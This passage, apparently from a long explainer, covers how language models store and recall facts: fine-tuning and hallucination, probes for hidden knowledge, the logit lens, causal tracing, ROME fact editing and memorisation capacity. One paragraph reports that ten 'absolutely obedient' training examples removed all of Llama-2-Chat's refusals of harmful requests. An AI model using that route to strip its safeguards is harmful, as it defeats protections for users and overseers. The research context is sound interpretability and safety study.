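| Unknown | None of the 170 right | 36% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

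After learning the new facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered all of these correctly with every prompt before. In other runs, Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts. The model learned the known ones much faster, and its accuracy on test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. A simple formula described the results well:

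$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. If the training set were half known and half unknown facts, accuracy would be about 40.6% once the model had learned all the known ones, then fall to 36.4% as it learned the unknown ones.

The last row of the table is also evidence of how much fine-tuning can reveal. Fine-tuning hardly ever brought out a fact that the model had failed to produce in 170 attempts. It had more effect on "maybe known" facts, which the model produced only sometimes. Accuracy on these was 60.1% after training on highly known examples and 69.9% after training on other "maybe known" ones. A fine-tuned model's score therefore depends on which facts the experimenter trains it on, even if none of them appears in the test.

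### Why new facts disturb old ones

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. Each unknown example rewards the model for answering without a basis, so it may learn to make things up in general. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view because the damage spread to unrelated questions. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders. When they replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model still answered.

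In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this explanation against another, in which new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, about as many as GPT-2 XL. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts reduced its accuracy on other known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

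The researchers then taught the model which countries invented places belong to. Some of the places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on a million facts about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. If the behavioural explanation were right, the damage should have been similar, because the model has no basis for either kind of answer.

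Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that were partly code, using 10,000 facts. The drop grew steadily as the model's hidden states for the invented names became more similar to those for real cities, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 points for fully realistic names.

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that pairs a list of numbers *k* for each place with the head's row *u* for its country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of a country *y* as an answer for Milan by

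$$\delta_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\;\bigl[u_y \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\bigr]\;\bigl[k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\bigr]$$

where *ū* is the average row under the model's current predictions. The first bracket is large for Greece, so the update pushes Milan towards Greece, by an amount that depends on how similar the two places' lists are. For a code, the second bracket is close to zero and Milan stays in Italy. This is a simplified picture of a real model, but it correctly predicts which names do the most damage.

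The results are strong evidence for interference, though interference may not explain everything Gekhman and colleagues saw. Facts about places could damage facts about company founders in this way only if the model represented places and companies similarly enough for one to disturb the other.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage by training only the attention parts of each layer. The model learned how to answer questions but learned only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%. When they trained only the feed-forward parts, the model learned the new facts, but the damage was as great as when they trained everything. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2's feed-forward parts matter most when it recalls a capital from its weights.

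The other change, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while limiting changes to its output. After one pass over known facts, the researchers froze a copy of the model. They then added a second penalty to the usual one, based on how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the copy's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

The model learned almost as many new facts as before, and its accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

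Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that even the 15-point fall may be a failure to recall the facts rather than a loss of them. Retraining the model on some of the old facts and testing it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did, would help settle this.

### Facts that fine-tuning cannot reach

A model can also store a fact in a form that is almost useless for answering questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birthday, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The models learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

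The results depended mainly on how the biographies had presented the facts:

| Biographies in the original training | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

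When trained on a single biography per person, the model recited the biographies accurately but answered only 9.7% of questions about them correctly. Most of its correct answers were birthdays, which always came directly after the name in the biography. It got 33% of those right. A model more than five times larger did no better, even after training on each biography 1,350 times. Fine-tuning that changed few weights helped only slightly, so forgetting during fine-tuning was not the main problem.

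To find where the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed early in the text could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time, but a probe placed just before the employer's name was right nearly every time. For an invented woman named Anya Briar Forger, the model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta", and a question that gives only her name doesn't include the birth date or the university.

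In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Because the employer sometimes comes first and sometimes last, the name is the only clue that is always available, so the model learns to associate the employer with the name. Fine-tuning then only has to teach the model to answer with the facts it already associates with the name.

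If this also happens in GPT-2, it should answer questions about Paris far more easily than questions about a person who appears on only one page of WebText. It may be able to continue that page and still fail every question about it, before and after fine-tuning. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem for GPT-2, because the experiment's models were trained on each biography hundreds of times, whereas GPT-2 had not learned all it could from WebText and may never have memorised the page.

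Ordinary text also helps models in ways these biographies did not. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding people with many varied biographies improved the answers about people with only one. Mixing questions into the original training helped too, raising accuracy with single biographies to 86.6%. WebText describes many famous people and probably includes many pages of questions and answers.

### What a fine-tuned copy says about the original

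If a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 produces a fact that the fine-tuning examples neither contained nor made easy to guess, the original model almost certainly stored that fact, because the copy had no other source for it. This is true even if the original never produced the fact under any prompt.

We learn much less from a wrong answer by the copy. Suppose a copy fine-tuned on the makers of products fails to name the capital of France. The simplest check is to ask the original model. If the original answers correctly, fine-tuning caused the failure. We can then briefly retrain the copy on other capitals, and if it names Paris, it had probably kept the fact.

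If the original model also fails, GPT-2 could still have stored the fact in a form that neither prompts nor fine-tuning can reach. A test is more likely to find the fact if it gives the original model a passage that leads up to it, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

### Chat models

All chat models are fine-tuned copies of a base model, and companies often keep the base model private, so outsiders can't test it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled far fewer facts than it had encoded, but they were testing a fine-tuned model. Pretraining may have stored some of the facts badly, or fine-tuning may have made them harder to recall. The study did allow for one effect of fine-tuning. A chat model may continue a passage reasonably without mentioning the fact, so the test of encoding also included a direct question.

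Ordinary chat training may do little harm to a model's recall of facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 instruction-and-response examples, and its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%, so the training could also make facts easier to recall. These figures come from a small model and one short round of training, while companies train their chat models for much longer. Some developers take precautions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on examples chosen to match what the models already knew.

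Refusals are even less informative about what a model knows than wrong answers are. Zheng and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused all the harmful requests in their test, and trained it on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient assistant. It then refused none of them. Training on ten refusals raised the refusal rate back to about 99%. Neither set of examples could have taught or erased much knowledge, so almost all that changed was the model's willingness to answer. When a chat model declines to explain something or answers "I don't know", the information may still be in its weights.

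## Can facts be read from the hidden states instead?

Before GPT-2 produces a word, its hidden states pass through the language model head and a decoding rule, and either step can hide a fact that is encoded in those states. A probe bypasses both steps by reading the hidden states directly. If it can pick out the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, the model may contain facts that its answers don't show.

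### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe does the same calculation as a two-label task head, but it can read the hidden state of any layer, not only the last. To build one for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last token of the statement. The probe then learns which weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state best separates the true statements from the false ones. The model's weights stay fixed, and the probe doesn't affect what the model writes.

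Researchers often score such probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. Probes can also read information about the things a text mentions from GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the smallest GPT-2 to sort names into types, for example to label Disney as an organisation. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 29.8% on a copy of the model with random weights.

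A probe that classifies "Lyon is the capital of France" as false doesn't show that the model has stored Paris as the capital. The model may only have information that rules out Lyon, just as a person may be sure that Napoleon didn't write a particular novel without knowing who did.

### Ranking all the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing many answers to the same question. They take every pair of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*, and count how often a score *S* puts the right one higher:

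$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,S(a) > S(\tilde a)\,\bigr]$$

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs. *K* is 1 if every right answer beats every wrong one, and a tie counts as a loss.

The score can come from the model's output or from its hidden states. One output score is the probability that the model would write the answer. Another is the probability that it would reply "correct" rather than "incorrect" when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. A linear probe computes the score from the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if *K* is clearly higher with the probe than with the best output score.

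One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
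| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probability of writing "Volvo" is higher than for every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so three pairs are in the right order. When asked directly, Gemma rates "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" above two. That puts five pairs in the right order, so *K* is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

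*K* depends only on the order of the scores, which makes the probe look more decisive than it was. The probe scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group", at 0.080 and 0.065. All six answers scored below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected every one if it had been used to judge them individually.

### Right answers that never came up

The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out capitals because there are only about 200 to choose from. They tested Gemma and two other chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all roughly five or six times the size of GPT-2 XL.

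For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer wasn't among these, so they added it by hand. Another language model then marked every candidate as right or wrong. A human check put its accuracy above 99%, although most of the cases were easy. For questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it marked as right were wrong.

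The probe gave the highest *K* for all three models on all four relations. On average, it was 40% higher than the best output score, the same relative increase as going from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output score always came from asking the model whether an answer was correct, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at writing them.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the samples contained it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer's absence from the samples shows that the model rarely produces it, not that it can't, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples.

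Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the samples. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, and the probe's choice was right on 23.7%. When they added missing reference answers to the candidates, the figure rose to 32.0%. Most of the improvement over greedy decoding therefore depended on adding right answers that were missing from the model's samples. Gemma, which had the largest gap in *K*, gained only one percentage point when the probe chose among its own samples.

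### What else the probe could be reading

The probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up some of the facts from them. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that gave away a test answer. For example, if the test asked who Marie Curie was married to, the training questions could not ask who Pierre Curie was married to. The filters they describe would still allow the same record label to answer both a training and a test question, so the probe could have learned that some record labels are more likely answers than others.

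The probe might also measure how likely an answer is under the model rather than whether it is right. In many earlier studies, researchers invented the false answers, so a probe could reject them just because the model gave them low probability. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model had produced. They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

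A probe could separate their training pairs by probability alone, because the right answer was always the model's greedy answer and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature. Probability can't fully explain the results, since a probe that measured only probability would have ranked BMW first. But the right answers in training also had to match the database's wording exactly, while the high-temperature samples may often have been oddly worded. A probe that had learned to score the database's style of wording higher would also give higher scores to the reference answers that the researchers added by hand, and the 9% figure depends on those answers.

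Villuri and colleagues found evidence of this kind of problem in their 2026 study of logical arguments. When models wrote the conclusions, a classifier using only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were right about as well as a probe did (0.870 against 0.856). In another test, they gave the model finished conclusions without the premises. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance, so much of what it detected was in the conclusion itself. A similar test for facts would give the probe "Volvo Buses" without the question.

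Another control is to read a different model's hidden states. If a probe on Llama can predict which questions Gemma will get right, it must be detecting something about the questions, such as how famous their subjects are. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own. However, the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On the questions where they differed, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. This suggests that hidden states carry some information about what a particular model remembers, but that this information accounts for a small part of a probe's success. These probes read only the question, so the result is less direct evidence about using hidden states to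 choose between answers.

Even a probe that detects memory may not detect truth. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, and a model may use this association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking the attention links between the subject's name and the last token. If the output changed a lot, the wrong answer had depended on the name. On Llama, existing error detectors reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for guesses, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that came from a strong association. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. The Volvo question is a counterexample, since the strong link between B58 and BMW did not mislead the probe, but it is only one question.

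The wording of a statement also affects what a probe can read. Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, negated them, translated them or put them in an unusual word order. They tested ten models, training new probes on the altered text so that the probes could adapt to it. The less the statements resembled ordinary text, the harder it became to separate true from false. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes impaired direct questioning more than probing. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. That may be so, but a typo in a name can also stop a model from identifying the person, even if it has stored the facts about them well.

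Few of these studies check what was in the model's training text, a gap that *LUMOS* (2026) calls a blind spot of the whole field. As with the Wikipedia passages, questions about people who are certainly absent from that text would make a good control.

### Hidden, or only badly asked for?

Even if the probe detects which answer is right, it can do so only when that answer is among those it is given. *K* therefore tests recognition rather than recall, like a multiple-choice exam, though it is harder than usual when the sampled answers include many plausible alternatives. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on which of the earlier standards one accepts.

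Villuri and colleagues argue that most "hidden" knowledge can also be read from a model's output probabilities. Their smallest model answered yes to every logic question, but "yes" outscored "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. This difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and the probe raised that only to 0.964. In a model with 8 billion weights, the two figures were 0.980 and 0.989.

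This explanation doesn't transfer easily to *Inside-Out*. A model biased towards saying "correct" will say it about right and wrong answers alike, and a bias that raises all the scores for a question equally doesn't affect *K*. Gemma gave four of the six answers about the Volvo more than 92%, but the error was in the order of its scores. The two studies also differ in subject, since checking an argument requires a calculation from premises in the prompt, while the maker of a bus has to come from the weights.

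Calderon and colleagues offer another reading, which follows from their own behavioural tests of encoding. Facts that seem accessible only through hidden states may be ordinary encoded facts that the model can recall in some contexts but not others. All 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* came from the same wording of the question, with an instruction to reply with only the answer. A Wikipedia passage about Swedish buses, or a chance to think first, might have led the model to answer "Volvo Buses" at once. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording because the experiment was already expensive. Both readings could be true of the same fact, but under Calderon's, a better prompt would recover the fact without a probe.

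### Looking at GPT-2's guesses layer by layer

A trained probe always leaves some doubt about what it learned in training. The logit lens needs no training, because it applies GPT-2's own language model head to the hidden states of an earlier layer. This gives every token a probability, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues later used it to watch "Poland" change to "Warsaw" across layers.

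In the first few layers, the top tokens are often nonsense or words that merely fit the grammar. A reasonable guess usually appears around the middle, and the later layers refine it. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 has to predict the word "billion" after "model with 175" in a description of GPT-3. The top token is "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the last layers.

The logit lens works because each GPT-2 layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the numbers keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer, though this isn't guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a 2023 paper on a refined version, found that the logit lens gave implausible results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The refined version trains a small translator for each layer to turn its hidden state into a prediction. Training the translators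 to match the model's final output, rather than a list of right answers, makes it hard for them to add facts that didn't come from the model.

A hidden state may contain a fact that the logit lens doesn't show. In another example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that had mentioned "plasma" and was about to repeat it. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but "plasma" reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. The earlier layers must have carried some record of the word in a form that the head couldn't read. nostalgebraist says the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model.

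### Damaging and restoring the Space Needle

Neither a probe nor the logit lens changes anything in the model, so neither can show which hidden states an answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this on GPT-2 XL with a method called causal tracing. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

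1. In the clean run, GPT-2 processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens of "The Space Needle". GPT-2 can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The remaining layers then run as usual.

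If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that was enough to bring the answer back. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for each token and layer maps where the information is. With a similar prompt ending "in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one state then raised it to 60.1%, that state's indirect effect would be 60 percentage points.

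Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. For the Space Needle, that token is the fragment "le". States just before the answer also mattered, as expected. But GPT-2 processes "le" without access to the words after it, so the state there can't depend on whether the sentence goes on to mention a location. GPT-2 seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle as soon as it has processed the name, and to select the relevant one later.

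The feed-forward steps appear to produce most of this effect. Restoring their output at the end of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention steps' output there recovered only 1.6.

A restored state might, however, carry only the identity of the Space Needle, with later layers retrieving Seattle. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the later feed-forward steps at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Evidently, the lowest layers had provided the name, and the middle feed-forward steps had added the facts associated with it.

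*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the same pattern in a small Gemma model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, though recall was more spread out in those models.

### Rewriting a fact

If the middle feed-forward steps store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues treated one table of weights *W* in such a step as a memory. It receives a list of numbers *k* that stands for the subject and returns a list *v* that stands for what the model has stored about it, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a list *v*\* that makes GPT-2 answer "Paris", then changed the table so that the Space Needle's list *k*\* returns it:

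$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

*C* summarises the lists the table usually receives, and Λ is the correction needed to produce *v*\*. The formula gives the change that least disturbs the table's other contents. The method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing.

Meng and colleagues used it to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. The edits also affected the text the model generated. After one changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

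The edits worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which fits the finding that models learn the two orders of a fact separately. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also notes that such edits succeeded much less often in later tests under conditions closer to ordinary use.

### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

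On average, edits at the middle layers, near where tracing had found the facts, carried over best to new wordings. This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the pattern held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured both the tracing effect and how well an edit worked at each of several layers.

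The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Editing at layer 6 worked even for the many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

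Edits at layer 6 succeeded 99% of the time, which may have left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, less effective editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where the location of a fact ought to matter more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

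They suggest that information builds up gradually over the layers and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing can still correctly show where the information was during a normal run.

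Even tracing doesn't find a single location for each fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different wordings, and the strongest effect came at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. The average pattern has held up well across models, but it is little help in locating any one fact.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe might detect from GPT-2's hidden state at " France" whether the country has a coast, even if no later layer uses this information to name the capital. Probes can detect many properties, from parts of speech to the positions of pieces on a game board. High accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on any of them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers turned from probes to interventions such as causal tracing.

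As *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, putting a clean state into a damaged run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while removing a state from a normal run, or replacing it with a damaged one, tests whether it is necessary. If several layers store the same fact, each may be sufficient and none necessary, so a model that still gives the answer after one layer is removed may have been using that layer.

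Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. To name the river that flows through the capital of France, for example, a model must first get from France to Paris, and then from Paris to the Seine. According to *Before the Word* (2026), Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models complete the first step in early layers and the second much later, and that copying a later state back corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The copied state came from the model itself, so the missing facts could not have come from labelled examples. However, if researchers try many pairs of layers and count an answer as corrected when any pair works, some of the corrected answers will be right by chance.

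One could try something similar on the 9% of questions from *Inside-Out* without settling what counts as knowledge. The test would be to strengthen the direction in Gemma's hidden states that the probe had learned to read, and see whether "Volvo Buses" begins to appear among the samples. If it did, and strengthening a random direction had no such effect, the probe would have found information that Gemma can use. If it didn't, the probe might still have found a real trace of the fact that Gemma doesn't use when it answers.

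## How many facts can a model hold?

Probes, tracing and edits deal with one fact at a time, so they can't measure how many facts GPT-2 has room for. Researchers measure this capacity in bits rather than by counting facts, because facts differ in size. For example, it takes more information to specify someone's date of birth than their country of birth.

### Facts in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose an experimenter picks a person's birthplace at random from 1,024 equally likely cities. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the city, because each halves the list and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the birthplace contains 10 bits of information. A fact with *D* equally likely answers contains log₂ *D* bits.

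A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the right answer a probability *p*, it has stored

$$\text{bits stored} = \log_2 D + \log_2 p$$

Identifying one city among 1,024 takes 10 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half has stored 10 − 1 = 9 bits, because it needs one more bit to identify the city. If it gives all 1,024 cities the same probability, it has stored no information about which one is right.

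Allen-Zhu and Li drew the facts in their invented biographies at random from fixed lists, so it is easy to work out how many bits each is worth:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birthplace | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Place of work | Determined by the employer | 0 |

That comes to about 47 bits per person, a third of which is the date of birth. The place of work adds nothing, because everyone works at their employer's headquarters. A model that has learned where the 263 companies are based can work out where a person works from their employer.

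The information in real facts is harder to measure. More people are born in some places than others, and a name like Jean Marais already makes some birthplaces likelier. The fact that he was born in France therefore carries less information than it would if every country were equally likely, but nobody can say exactly how much less.

### Two measurements of capacity

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the GPT-2 design on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of information per weight, whatever their size and shape or the kind of facts. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people, so the stored facts were usable.

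The figure depends heavily on the training:

| Training or storage | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 8 bits afterwards | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits afterwards | 0.7 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 |
| Each fact appears 100 times, and seven-eighths of the text is junk | 0.05 |

The last row is calculated from a reported twentyfold loss. Junk did much less harm when the useful facts appeared more often. It also did less harm when a special token marked the useful passages, which raised the figure from 0.05 to about 0.5. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The models learned to favour the marked passages without advance information about which ones were useful.

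In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings of random tokens instead of biographies. Earlier tokens in such a string give no clue to later ones, so a model can predict the string better than chance only by memorising it. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the number of bits it had memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

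The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the second as a refinement of the first. The 3.6 figure is for random strings, which a model can memorise by learning to continue them from the beginning. The 2 figure is for facts about invented people. To answer a question about one of them, the model has to connect the fact with the person's name and recognise it in different wordings. As we saw, a model can recite a biography and still fail nearly every question about it. The model also has to use some of its weights to learn the English the biographies are written in, which isn't counted in the 2 bits.

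On ordinary text, the memorisation that Morris and colleagues measure leaves out most well-known facts. They subtract whatever a larger reference model, trained on much more text, can already predict:

$$\text{memorised}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If both models give "Paris" a probability of 99% after "The capital of France is", the result is zero bits. Morris and colleagues count such knowledge as generalisation, because it concerns the world that produced the text rather than one particular document. This is sensible for studying privacy, for example, but it would be a poor way to count the capitals GPT-2 has learned.

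Measured capacity varies between experiments and can fall well below 2 or 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which small models memorised random labels and stored 0.78 bits per weight.

### What the figures imply for GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 has 1,542 million weights. At 2 bits each, it could hold 3.08 billion bits of facts, or about 385 megabytes. At 3.6 bits each, it could memorise about 690 megabytes of random strings. Its training text, WebText, was 40 gigabytes, roughly 100 times the first figure and 60 times the second. Text is repetitive, so WebText contains far less than 40 gigabytes of information, but even compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be several times too big to fit in the model.

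Even the smaller capacity would hold about 300 million birthplaces at 10 bits each, or complete biographies of roughly 60 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

GPT-2 almost certainly holds much less than this. The models in the experiments had to see each fact 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per weight. WebText probably mentions the capital of France more often than that, but most of the people in it must appear on only a few pages. At 100 appearances per fact, the estimate halves to about 190 megabytes. GPT-2 also had to use some of its weights to predict text other than facts, such as opinions, jokes and advertisements. It was still underfitting WebText when its training ended, whereas the models in the experiments had trained until they could store no more.

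The models in these studies also differ from GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li changed GPT-2's method of marking token positions and left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The largest model listed in Morris and colleagues' capacity estimates has 6.9 million weights, so applying their result to GPT-2 XL means assuming that it holds for a model more than 200 times larger.

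So 385 and 690 megabytes are best read as rough upper limits, since they are the most that certain training methods achieved and another method might do better. Nobody has measured how much GPT-2 stores. To measure it, one would need to know which facts were in WebText and how easily a model could have guessed each of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li use the same arithmetic to estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. By their count, these sources contain 20.5 billion words and the model could store 14 billion bits. The estimate therefore holds only if words carry less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, which they say they believe but haven't measured.

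### Asking a model to list its facts

Another approach is to have a model write down everything it knows. Hu, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *GPTKB* with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model. They asked it for all the facts it knew about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, as triples of subject, relation and object. They then asked about every person, place and organisation named in the answers, such as MIT, and repeated this with each new set of answers. The process took 27 hours, cost $2,200 and produced 105 million triples about 2.9 million subjects.

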